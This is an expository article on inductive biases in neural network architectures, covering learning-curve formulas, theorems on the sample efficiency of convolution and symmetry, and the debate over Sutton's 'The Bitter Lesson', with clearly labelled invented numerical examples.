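# Built-in structure versus more data: when architectures with strong inductive biases win and when they lose

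## What an inductive bias is and what it does to a learning curve

In machine learning, an inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer some solutions over others. Every learner has one, because a finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many general rules, and predicting new cases requires favouring some of those rules. The bias can come from the training procedure, a penalty on complicated answers, or the architecture, which is the fixed layout of a neural network that determines what it can compute and what it learns easily. Researchers also call an inductive bias a prior.

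Engineers disagree about how much knowledge of a domain to build into an architecture. Some design networks around facts they already know, such as that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a photograph. Others prefer general-purpose networks with more data and computation, as Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, recommended in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Both approaches have succeeded, and which one does better on a given problem depends heavily on the number of training examples.

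*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) illustrates inductive bias with a learner that must predict which blocks will stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube that stays and a small red sphere that rolls off. A learner that prefers rules about size and colour concludes that small blue blocks are stable, while one that considers only shape concludes that cubes are. Both rules fit both examples, but only the second predicts that a small blue sphere will roll. Nothing in the data favoured shape, and if colour had determined stability, the preference for shape would have been a handicap. The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this by showing that no learner beats any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. A bias can help only because real problems are not a uniform sample of possible ones.

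The strength of an inductive bias is separate from its correctness. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) called a bias strong when it leaves the learner few candidate rules to consider. Gordon and desJardins call a bias correct if the true rule is among the candidates it leaves, however few there are.

A hard bias makes some functions impossible to represent, while a soft bias keeps them all available but prefers some to others. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) compares a model restricted to quadratic curves, which has a hard bias, with one that allows polynomials up to the 15th order but penalises higher-order terms more, which has a soft bias. If the points lie on a line, the penalised fit is a line, and higher terms are used only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. On three regression problems of different complexity, the penalised 15th-order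 polynomial matched or beat both the quadratic and the unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every training-set size. Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. These problems involve only one-dimensional curves, though, and the penalty suits them. Wilson also points out that penalising every coefficient equally gives a misleading preference for middling orders, so a soft bias must also be well chosen. In neural networks, according to *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026), soft biases usually come from penalty terms, extra training objectives and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

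### Three architectures and what they assume

The fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), computes each output as a weighted sum of all the inputs followed by a simple nonlinear function, with a separate weight for every pair of input and output. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) describes its assumptions about how inputs relate to each other as very weak, since any input can interact with any other. For a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, one such layer with as many outputs as inputs needs 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million, weights. If the pixels of every training image are scrambled in the same way, an MLP will learn about as well as before, because its architecture contains no information about which pixels are neighbours.

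A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the image, computing the same weighted sum at each position, so a 3-by-3 filter needs only nine weights. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both assumptions suit photographs, where neighbouring pixels vary together and the statistics are similar across regions. Wilson describes the convolutional network as an MLP with most weights deleted and the rest forced to be equal in groups. These constraints are a hard bias, because a convolutional layer can compute only some of the functions an MLP layer can.

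Attention, the core operation of the transformer, works by content. Each output is a weighted average over all the inputs:

$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha(x_i, x_j)\,\psi_v(x_j)$$

Here $\psi_v$ is a learned linear map. To compute the weight $\alpha(x_i, x_j)$, the layer takes the dot product of learned projections of inputs $i$ and $j$, then applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A few inputs can get most of the weight, so the layer can pick out a handful of relevant words from a long text wherever they appear. It uses the same projections at every position.

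How strong an inductive bias is depends on the domain and on the architecture it is compared with, so architectures have no single ranking from weak to strong. Attention assumes less about images than convolution does, because nothing in it favours nearby pixels. It assumes more about sequences than an MLP that reads all the tokens (the pieces into which a language model splits text) at once, because the MLP has a separate weight for every position, while attention applies the same rule to every position.

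Even attention without position signals or masks makes a strong assumption, that the order of its inputs doesn't matter. Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, restate the result that shuffling the inputs of a self-attention layer shuffles its outputs in the same way and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Transformers therefore add a position signal so that word order can affect the output. Mijangos and colleagues also show how masking, which blocks chosen connections, adds assumptions back. Letting each word attend only to earlier ones assumes an order, and limiting it to the last few also assumes that only recent words matter.

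### Symmetry, augmentation and learning from the prompt

The shuffling property is a case of equivariance, which means that when the input transforms, the output transforms in the matching way. Formally, $f(gx) = g f(x)$, where $g$ might be a shift of three pixels to the right. If the cat shifts, the convolutional layer's map of detected features shifts with it. If the output stays the same, $f(gx) = f(x)$, the function is invariant, which is the right behaviour for the final label "cat". Real convolutional networks have these properties only approximately. Wilson notes that aliasing, the distortion that coarse sampling introduces, breaks their equivariance, and that transformers trained on images can end up more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks.

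Data augmentation teaches a model a symmetry through examples. The model trains on altered copies of the data, such as shifted or slightly rotated pictures, and learns that the alterations do not matter. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas et al., 2023) counts this as an inductive bias too, because someone has to know which alterations are harmless. For example, a photograph of a coin still shows a coin when turned upside down, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9.

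In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. For example, a language model might read five invented words, each with a label, and then label a sixth by the same rule. When the same model names the capital of France, it relies on in-weights learning, which is what training has stored in the weights. The five labelled words are a very small training set, and many rules fit them, so the model still needs a bias to choose among the rules. Much of that bias comes from its earlier training rather than from anything an engineer specified.

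### Data, compute and parameters

Training a model can be limited by data (the number of training examples), compute (the number of arithmetic operations) or parameters (the adjustable weights), and arguments about built-in structure often confuse the three. A model with few parameters can still need a lot of compute. For example, a convolution filter with nine weights, applied at 1,024 positions, does 9,216 multiplications. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from language models. Its large standard transformer has 738 million parameters, while its large ALBERT, a transformer that reuses one set of weights in every layer, has 34 million. The two need nearly the same number of operations to process an input (34.3 and 31.6 on the same scale).

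Whether more of one of the three helps depends on which of them is the current limit. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained speech recognisers of several sizes on growing amounts of audio. The model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours, the one with 6 million at around 860 hours, and one with 87 million kept improving well beyond that. At 500 hours, the smallest model was data-rich, meaning that its own limits set its error and more audio would not have helped, while the largest was still data-limited.

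### Error as a floor plus a falling term

A learning curve plots test error against the amount of training data $D$. Over much of its range a simple formula describes it well:

$$E(D) = a + b\,D^{-c}$$

The floor $a$ is the error that remains with unlimited data. The second term is the extra error from having only $D$ examples, and the scaling exponent $c$ sets how fast it falls as $D$ grows. Hestness and colleagues fitted this form to translation models of fixed size with a relative error below 0.6%. The form fails when there is too little data to learn anything. Their image classifiers did no better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per class.

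The problem itself sets part of a learning curve's error floor. For a simplified image-reconstruction task, *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) gives an error bound made up of a floor that depends on the noise, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. Once those terms are small compared with the floor, more images help very little. The model sets the rest of the floor, and a prior can raise that part.

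A standard bound that Wilson uses shows why a prior acts on the two terms differently. Let $P(h)$ be the weight that the prior gives to a rule $h$ before any data arrive. With high probability, the rule's error on new data exceeds its error on the training set by no more than a penalty proportional to

$$\sqrt{\bigl(k + \log(1/P(h))\bigr)/D}$$

where $k$ is a constant that grows with the confidence one demands of the bound. A correct strong prior puts a lot of weight on the true rule, so $\log(1/P)$ is small and the penalty shrinks. Say one prior needs 100 bits to single out the true rule and another needs 1,600. Leaving $k$ aside, the second prior's penalty is four times as large. A hard prior that excludes the true rule gives it $P = 0$, and no amount of data makes up for that. The learner has to settle for some other rule with a higher error, and the floor rises. A soft prior that merely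 disfavours the true rule leaves the floor where it was and costs extra examples. (This is an upper bound, so it tells you how the terms behave and not what error a given network will reach.)

### An invented crossover

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a strong and slightly wrong prior has error $0.10 + 1/\sqrt{D}$ on an amount of data $D$, and a model with a weak prior has error $0.02 + 4/\sqrt{D}$. The weak-prior model has a lower error limit as data grows, but its error rises faster as data becomes scarce. The square root is the textbook case, and *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives $D^{-1/2}$ and $D^{-1}$ as the typical rates for models with finitely many dimensions. Setting the two errors equal gives $0.08 = 3/\sqrt{D}$, so $\sqrt{D} = 37.5$ and $D \approx 1{,}406$. The strong-prior model has lower error below this crossover, and the weak-prior model has lower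 error above it.

Now suppose augmentation cuts the weak model's coefficient from 4 to 2 but doesn't help the strong model, whose architecture already contains the symmetry. The crossover is then where $0.08 = 1/\sqrt{D}$, so it falls to $D \approx 156$.

| Training examples | Strong prior | Weak prior | Weak prior, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.420 | 0.220 |
| 156 | 0.180 | 0.340 | 0.180 |
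| 1,000 | 0.132 | 0.146 | 0.083 |
| 1,406 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

Halving one coefficient moved the crossover ninefold because the crossover depends on the square of the difference between the coefficients. It also depends on the square of the difference between the floors. If the strong prior were only half as wrong, with a floor of 0.06, the unaugmented weak model would need 5,625 examples to match the strong one.

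The exponent affects the crossover even more. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 on real tasks, well below the textbook 0.5. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0.25 in the invented example moves the crossover from about 1,400 examples to about 2 million. A claim like "transformers need a million examples to beat convolution" therefore applies to one training recipe on one problem, and a modest change to either can shift the number by orders of magnitude.

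### Three patterns

A comparison between a more and a less structured model can show three patterns.

The curves can cross, either because the structured model has the higher floor, as above, or because the model that starts behind has the larger exponent.

If both models have the same floor and exponent and differ only in the coefficient $b$, their errors above the floor stay a constant factor apart as the training set grows, and plots of those errors on logarithmic axes are parallel. With an exponent of one half and coefficients of 1 and 4, the model with the weaker bias always needs sixteen times as many examples to match the other.

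The third possibility is that the gap widens because the model already ahead also has the better exponent. The absolute difference in error may still shrink, but the ratio of the two errors grows, and so does the multiple of data that the weaker model needs to match the stronger one.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved when a correct symmetry produces the second pattern and when it produces the third. Kernel regression is a method that predicts from the similarity between a new point and the training points. Its best achievable excess error, when the target has a known symmetry and the learner uses it, scales as

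$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}}{D}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise, $s$ measures how smooth the target is, and vol and $d$ are the volume and dimension of the space that remains once points related by the symmetry count as one. A finite symmetry group divides the volume by the number of its elements, so each example does the work of that many. If the answer does not change when you turn or mirror a square grid, which has eight such symmetries, one example is worth eight: a constant factor. A continuous symmetry also removes a dimension, and that changes the exponent. Take a target on the surface of a sphere with $s = 2$. The exponent is 2/3. If the target does not change when the sphere spins about a fixed axis, $d$ drops from 2 to 1 and the exponent rises to 0.8, so a thousandfold increase in data makes the symmetric learner's advantage about 2.5 times larger than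 it was. The theorem requires the symmetry to be exact, and neural networks behave like kernel methods only in certain regimes.

Experiments on neural networks have found more than one of these patterns. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures lowered the curve without changing its exponent. In word prediction, two quite different recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, had exponents that agreed to within about 1%. Tay and colleagues tested more than 100 language models from ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the slopes differed greatly. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, although another architecture did better at several sizes. The Performer, a transformer that approximates attention with less computation, cut its pretraining loss by 2.7% between the base and large sizes, compared with 8.4% for the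 ordinary transformer. The two findings are compatible because the studies scaled different things. Hestness and colleagues increased the data and let the models grow to fit it, while Tay and colleagues increased model size and kept the number of training steps fixed, so their curves cross as compute increases.

Real learning curves are also less regular than the formula. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) is a database of learning curves for 28 learners on 265 classification datasets, mostly small tables. About 14% of the curves either got worse somewhere as data increased or broke the rule of diminishing returns. The rate for MLPs was among the highest, at 28%, though standardising the inputs fixed most of these problems. For ensembles of decision trees it was only 2 to 3%. The paper also tests a common shortcut for choosing a model, which trains every candidate on a little data,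 drops the poorest, and repeats with more. The shortcut nearly always found the best or second-best learner when the candidates' curves rarely crossed, and did so less often when they crossed a lot. In the invented example, if it started with 100 examples, it would drop the weak prior, which has more than twice the error of the strong one at that point, even though the strong prior has nearly twice the error of the weak one at 10,000.

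## 1980 to 2018: why built-in structure was thought necessary, and what it was later proved to save

### Why a learner cannot do without bias

The case for built-in structure started with a counting argument. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) concluded that a program that assumes nothing beyond its examples cannot classify any new case.

Suppose objects have three yes-or-no features, which makes eight possible objects, and a rule labels each one edible or inedible. Each object can get either label, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. After a learning program has seen five labelled objects, eight rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other three. For any unseen object, four of those rules label it edible and four label it inedible. Even after seven labelled objects, two rules remain, and they give the eighth object opposite labels. The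 program has no basis for classifying objects it hasn't seen unless it has a bias, which can come from knowledge of the domain or from a preference for simple rules.

The same count explains the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. If the eight surviving rules are equally likely to be true, any method of guessing the three missing labels gets half of them right on average. Likewise, every learner averages 50% on examples outside its training set when all two-class problems are weighted equally. Weighting them equally amounts to tossing a fair coin for each label, so the training labels contain no information about the others. A careful learner therefore does no better on average than one that predicts the opposite of whatever the evidence suggests. The theorem is a reason to design a special learner for each problem only if real problems resemble coin tosses, though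 people have often cited it as one.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, asked a more practical question, which was how much data a flexible learner needs. Let $f_S(x)$ be the prediction for input $x$ after training on a set $S$, and $g(x)$ the best possible prediction. Averaged over all training sets of a given size, the squared error splits in two:

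$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(f_S(x)-g(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[f_S(x)]-g(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_S\big[(f_S(x)-\mathbb{E}_S[f_S(x)])^2\big]$$

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average prediction is from the correct one. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Bias here means systematic error, so a strong inductive bias causes none if it is correct. Consider a method that predicts by averaging the answers of the $k$ most similar training examples. If $k$ covers the whole training set, the method gives every input the same answer, so it has almost no variance but a lot of bias. If $k = 1$, the bias is small, but one unusual example can change the prediction completely.

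The dilemma is that a learner flexible enough to have low bias on any problem has high variance, which only more examples, not faster hardware, can reduce. Geman and colleagues accepted that flexible methods worked on some problems, such as at General Motors, where a decision-tree method using 470 examples and 80 process variables had cut the scrap rate for cast engine parts by more than 75%. But they wrote that a large enough training set "exists only in theory" for the perceptual task of reading any legible handwritten character, in any style, size or lighting. They concluded that learning complex tasks is essentially impossible unless designers put carefully chosen biases into the architecture.

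The bias-variance decomposition in "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" (1992) is algebra, but the conclusion that structure must be built in also depends on a forecast of how much data people would ever collect and an assumption that larger networks have more variance. That assumption looked doubtful even then. In the paper's own experiments, adding units to a network produced the expected trade-off on artificial data but more complicated results on handwritten digits. Networks with more weights than training examples now routinely generalise well.

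### Weight sharing in practice

Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories had already built the kind of network Geman and colleagues were asking for, a 1989 convolutional network that read handwritten postcode digits. Its design reduces the number of weights in two separate ways, and the savings are easy to count in a very small layer.

A 3-by-3 filter fits in four positions on a 4-by-4-pixel image, so the layer has four outputs. If every output had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need 16 × 4 = 64 weights. Locality, the rule that an output may depend only on the nine pixels under the filter, cuts this to 9 × 4 = 36. Weight sharing, the rule that all four positions use the same filter, cuts it to 9. Both savings grow with the image. At 32 by 32 pixels the filter has 900 positions, so locality alone leaves 8,100 weights, and sharing reduces them to 9. LeCun's whole network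 had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 independent weights. It learned from 7,291 digits and misread about 5% of the test digits.

Convolutional networks were a minority interest in computer vision until 2012. That year's ImageNet challenge required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from. According to Mialon's *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2022), AlexNet's win was the first by a convolutional network over competitors that did not use deep learning. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. This was strong evidence for convolution but not a clean test of built-in structure, because AlexNet also had about 60 million weights, trained on graphics processors and learned from augmented copies of its images. Mialon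 attributes the rise of deep learning to the growth of data and computing power, since the networks had been around for years. The contest showed that a structured network could make use of a million images, but nobody ran the matching experiment with an unstructured network and far more data.

### How many examples convolution saves

Practitioners attributed the success of convolution to its inductive bias, but for three decades they had no proof that a fully connected network needs more examples on any particular task. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one, so comparing what the two can represent cannot prove that convolution has an advantage. A proof has to show that training will not find the imitation. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) found a way to show this without following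 the details of training.

The argument uses rotational symmetry. A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network depends on the input $x$ only through a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, which doesn't change if you rotate $x$ and $w$ in the same way. Gradient descent adjusts $w$ by adding multiples of the training inputs, so rotating the inputs rotates its steps too. If the weights start as independent Gaussian random numbers, the starting point has no preferred direction either. So training and testing on rotated data gives the same predictions, on average over the random start, as using the original data. The network therefore gets no benefit from each number in the input being a separate pixel.

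Li and colleagues begin with a toy case in which each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all zero except one, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the sign of that number. A learner with rotation symmetry can use only the dot products between a new input and the training inputs. When the non-zero entry is in a position that no training example covered, every dot product is zero and the learner has to guess. With fewer than $d/2$ examples this happens at least half the time, so the learner is wrong at least a quarter of the time. A filter one number wide, shared across all positions, has to learn only one sign.

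In the main theorem the input is $2d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the label records whether the squares of the first $d$ add up to more than the squares of the last $d$. A learner with rotation symmetry that succeeds here must succeed equally well on every rotated version of the task. Those versions include all the rules of the form

$$\text{label} = \mathrm{sign}(u^\top U v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two halves of the input and $U$ is any $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). Such a matrix has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, and a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information. To get the error below a certain fixed level, the learner therefore needs a number of examples that grows as $d^2$. For $d = 100$ it has 4,950 parameters to pin down. A two-layer convolutional network that squares the numbers and adds them up within each half only has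 to learn how to weigh two totals, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on $d$.

The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth and width, trained with any learning-rate schedule, with or without momentum and an $\ell_2$ penalty on the squared weights. It does not cover Adam, the optimiser used for most modern networks, because Adam rescales each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special. Adam still has a weaker symmetry, in that scrambling the order of the pixels makes no difference. For learners with that symmetry, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap on a task that resembles texture recognition. Each image is a strip of $d$ pixels, two of them white, and the learner must tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or separated by one pixel. These learners need at least $d/10$ examples to get the error down to 25%, which is 100 for a strip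 of 1,000 pixels. A convolutional network can, with 99% probability, learn to get every case right from nine examples, whatever the length of the strip.

Li and colleagues also trained networks to tell which of two colour channels in a 32-by-32 image had the larger sum of squared pixel values. Convolutional networks consistently beat fully connected ones, on both random noise and photographs. But the task was artificial even on photographs, and the theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, which look nothing like real images.

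Lahoti, Karp and colleagues made this objection in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024) and proved a similar result for a task closer to vision. Each image has $k$ patches of $d$ pixels. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, the rest is noise, and the learner must tell which of the two is present. The table gives their bounds for 100 patches of 25 pixels, leaving out constants, logarithms and the noise level, which scales every row equally.

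| Network | What it has built in | Weights | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | nothing | 250,000 | at least 250,000 ($k^2d$) |
| Locally connected | locality | 2,500 | 2,500 to 12,500 ($kd$ to $k(k+d)$) |
| Convolutional | locality and sharing | 25 | at most 125 ($k+d$) |

The fully connected network needs $k$ times as many training examples because it must learn where the patches are, and $k$ times as many again because it must learn the same pattern separately in each patch. Locality removes the first factor and weight sharing removes the second.

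Weight sharing makes the layer equivariant, but it also reduces the number of independent weights. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, found that some ways of sharing weights that do not respect the symmetry have generalisation bounds similar to those that do. So for the networks they studied, part of the saving may come from having fewer weights to fit rather than from the symmetry itself. They also found that locality improves the bounds, but a more local filter can express less.

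### The gain from symmetry, in the simplest case

Linear regression lets one isolate the effect of symmetry exactly, whereas comparing two architectures mixes it with other differences. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) starts from the fact that any predictor is the sum of a symmetric part and a remainder that averages to zero over the symmetry's transformations. If the true answer is symmetric and transformed inputs are as common as the originals, removing the remainder lowers the expected squared error by exactly the remainder's average square.

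For ordinary least squares with $d$ Gaussian inputs, $n$ training examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected gain when $n > d + 1$ is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1}$$

where $\dim A$ counts the independent directions that the symmetry rules out. Suppose there are 100 inputs. If their order does not matter, the only admissible linear rule gives every input the same weight, so the symmetry removes 99 directions. If the only symmetry is that flipping the sign of the first input makes no difference, it removes one. With 201 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the gains are 0.99 and 0.01. So a true symmetry can be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how many wrong answers it excludes.

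The gain also shrinks as data accumulates, from 0.99 to 0.099 at 1,101 examples, but the ratio of the two errors stays constant. Plain least squares has an excess error of $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$, and the learner that ignores order has one hundredth of that at every sample size above the threshold. The two error curves are therefore parallel on logarithmic axes and never cross, although the difference eventually becomes too small to matter.

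A model can get this gain without having the symmetry built into its architecture. Elesedy and Zaidi's result applies to any predictor, so one can train an unstructured model and then average its outputs over transformed copies of each test input. This takes a lot of computation when the group of transformations is large or continuous, so in practice people average over a sample of the transformations.

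### Good solutions that ordinary training misses

A fully connected network can represent everything a convolutional one can, so its training can start from a convolutional solution. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (2019), d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a three-layer convolutional network for 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved copies along the way. They then converted each copy into a fully connected network that computes the same function, with zeros for the missing connections and repeated values for the shared weights, and trained it for another 100 epochs with every weight free to change.

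The convolutional network reached about 72% accuracy. A fully connected network of the same size as the converted ones, trained from an ordinary random start, reached 55 to 58%, and every converted network did better than that. Those converted after about 20 epochs of convolutional training ended up more accurate than the fully trained convolutional network. Even a network converted before any training reached about 62.5%, so part of the benefit came from the starting point alone.

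The conversion produces a good solution in the larger space, so such solutions were already known to exist. The experiment showed that gradient descent stays near them once it is there, and that some nearby solutions are even better. The weights outside the local patches never made up more than 8% of the total weight norm, against about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. These weights were useless on their own, but they helped when combined with the filters by matching rough silhouettes of whole objects, which a small filter cannot do.

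This fits with the proofs, because a converted network starts with its weights concentrated in local patches and so lacks the rotation symmetry and indifference to pixel order that the proofs require. Convolution acted as a hard bias during the first epochs and a soft one afterwards, and this combination beat keeping the hard bias to the end. The result also held with Adam, and with AlexNet on a 100-class version of the task. The method is impractical, since the converted network can take up several orders of magnitude more memory than the original. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the second phase used a learning rate ten times smaller, and d'Ascoli and colleagues say it is unclear what a fair rate would be.

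### The reply to no free lunch

Wolpert's theorem depends on real problems looking like coin tosses, but *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) argued that they don't. It measured structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Fewer than one in 500 random sequences can be shortened by even ten bits, but real labels compress well. A trained network that predicts labels better than chance can compress them, because one can store the network and a list of corrections in place of the labels. Goldblum and colleagues did this for image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tried, and proved that no network of bounded size can do it for large sets of random labels.

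They also argued that neural networks favour simple solutions, whatever they were designed for. They arranged the columns of tables, such as records of flight delays, as the pixels of images and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks performed well even though neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relation to each other. Untrained language models with random weights also generated simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

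Goldblum and colleagues concluded from this that a single flexible model with a soft preference for simplicity can serve both small and large datasets. This claim goes beyond refuting the use people made of Wolpert's theorem, and it is less secure because simplicity depends on the learner. The rule in Li and colleagues' theorem can be written in one line, but a fully connected network still needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to learn it, because the rule is no simpler for that network than any of its rotated versions. A general preference for simple answers makes learning possible, but the number of examples needed depends on how simple the solution is for the particular learner.

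Their experiment on dataset size combined two image classifiers. GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network, does well on CIFAR-10 and poorly on ImageNet. The Vision Transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image and which overtook convolutional networks on large datasets after 2020, does the reverse. Goldblum and colleagues trained both and mixed their output scores:

$$c \cdot \text{ViT} + (1-c) \cdot \text{GoogLeNet}$$

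They added a penalty $\lambda c^2$ to the training loss, so that the mixture relied on the transformer only as far as the data justified it. The mixture matched the better of the two models on both the smallest and the largest datasets. This supports their claim that nobody has to choose the architecture by hand for each dataset size. It is weaker evidence that specialised structure is unnecessary, because on the small datasets the mixture did well by relying on a convolutional network.

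## 2019: Sutton's essay and the replies to it

The best-known argument against built-in structure is about computation, whereas the proofs that favour convolution are about the number of training examples. Sutton made the argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a year before the first of those proofs. He begins with the price of computation, which had fallen exponentially for decades. Most AI researchers, he writes, work as if the amount of computation were fixed, in which case adding knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, vastly more computation becomes available. If the amount a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it grows fourfold during a three-year project and about a hundredfold in ten years. A method that can use the extra computation then overtakes one that can't.

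Sutton draws on four cases. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by relying on search, which means looking ahead through enormous numbers of moves and replies. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by exploiting special features of the game, and that effort proved irrelevant or worse once programs could search well at scale. The Go programs also learned by self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from the results to estimate how good a position is.

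In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimate the probability of each step from data. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later beat them with less built-in knowledge, more computation and huge training sets. In vision, earlier researchers looked for edges and simple solid shapes, or used SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing image patches. Sutton writes that the field has discarded all this, and that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

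He sums up the history in four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run it plateaus, and it can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton fully accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. He describes a crossover like the one between two learning curves, but with computation, or simply time, on the horizontal axis instead of the number of examples. He attributes the plateau of knowledge-based methods partly to how researchers work. He says that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but that time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and that researchers become attached to their approach. He also says that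 built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method until it can no longer make good use of a bigger computer.

Sutton's advice goes further than the history he describes. He says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, because these belong to an endlessly complex outside world, and should build in only the methods that can discover such things. But convolution builds in shift symmetry, and by his own account it was the main built-in structure that computer vision still used in 2019.

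### Three claims that people take from the essay

People cite the essay for at least three different claims, and evidence against one can leave the others untouched.

The compute claim is that a weakly structured model wins if it has enough computation. To test it, you hold the training examples fixed and keep giving that model more computation, as extra size, training time or search. If its error levels off above the structured model's, the claim is false for that problem. Showing that the weakly structured model is behind today isn't enough, since Sutton predicts that too. Li and colleagues' theorem already refutes the claim in an artificial case, where with too few examples their fully connected network stays wrong however much computation it gets.

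The data claim is that the weakly structured model wins if it has enough examples. This must eventually happen when the structured model has a hard prior that is slightly wrong, provided the weakly structured model can learn the right answer. When the prior is exactly right, the weakly structured model can at most catch up. Learning curves that stay parallel on logarithmic axes, or move apart, over several orders of magnitude of data would refute the claim. Elesedy and Zaidi's linear regression behaves like this. We need experiments to find out whether large neural networks do too, and the cleanest ones use molecules, whose energy doesn't change when you rotate them.

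The architecture claim is that the choice of architecture hardly matters once compute and data are equal. It would be refuted if two well-tuned models given equal data and compute still differed in performance as both data and compute grew. Tay and colleagues' language models, which improved at very different rates with scale, already count against it. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (Beren, 2020) gave other examples. No amount of computation available at the time could make a 1990s-style MLP classify ImageNet, and basic recurrent networks modelled text far worse than transformers even with much more compute and data. Beren argued that most progress came from inventing structures that could use more computing power. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet also fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, when cheaper hardware alone would have cut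 the cost about 11-fold.

The architecture claim is also hard to reconcile with the data claim. If two learning curves cross, the choice of architecture matters everywhere except near the crossing. Sutton recommends methods that keep improving with computation over methods that stop, but he never says that architecture doesn't matter. Anna Rogers's *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, distinguishes a "soft" reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have lost to methods relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard reading.

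### When computation can replace data

Chess and Go have a property that most learning problems lack, which is that a program can make its own examples. The rules say exactly which moves are legal and who has won, so each new game costs only the computation needed to play it. Let $g$ be the compute it takes to generate one example and learn from it. A total budget $C$ then buys $D = C/g$ examples, and the learning curve becomes

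$$E = a + b\,(C/g)^{-c}$$

The error now falls as compute grows, with the same exponent as for data. When the examples are photographs or medical records, $D$ is fixed at the number people have collected, so the second term is fixed too.

In the invented crossover example from earlier, with 1,000 examples, the model with the weak prior has an error of 0.146 and the one with the strong prior 0.132. Suppose computation becomes a hundred times cheaper over ten years. If the examples come from self-play, both models can now train on 100,000 of them, and the error falls to 0.033 with the weak prior and 0.103 with the strong one. If the examples are 1,000 scans of a rare disease, cheaper computation doesn't add more scans, so the errors don't change and the model with the strong prior is still ahead.

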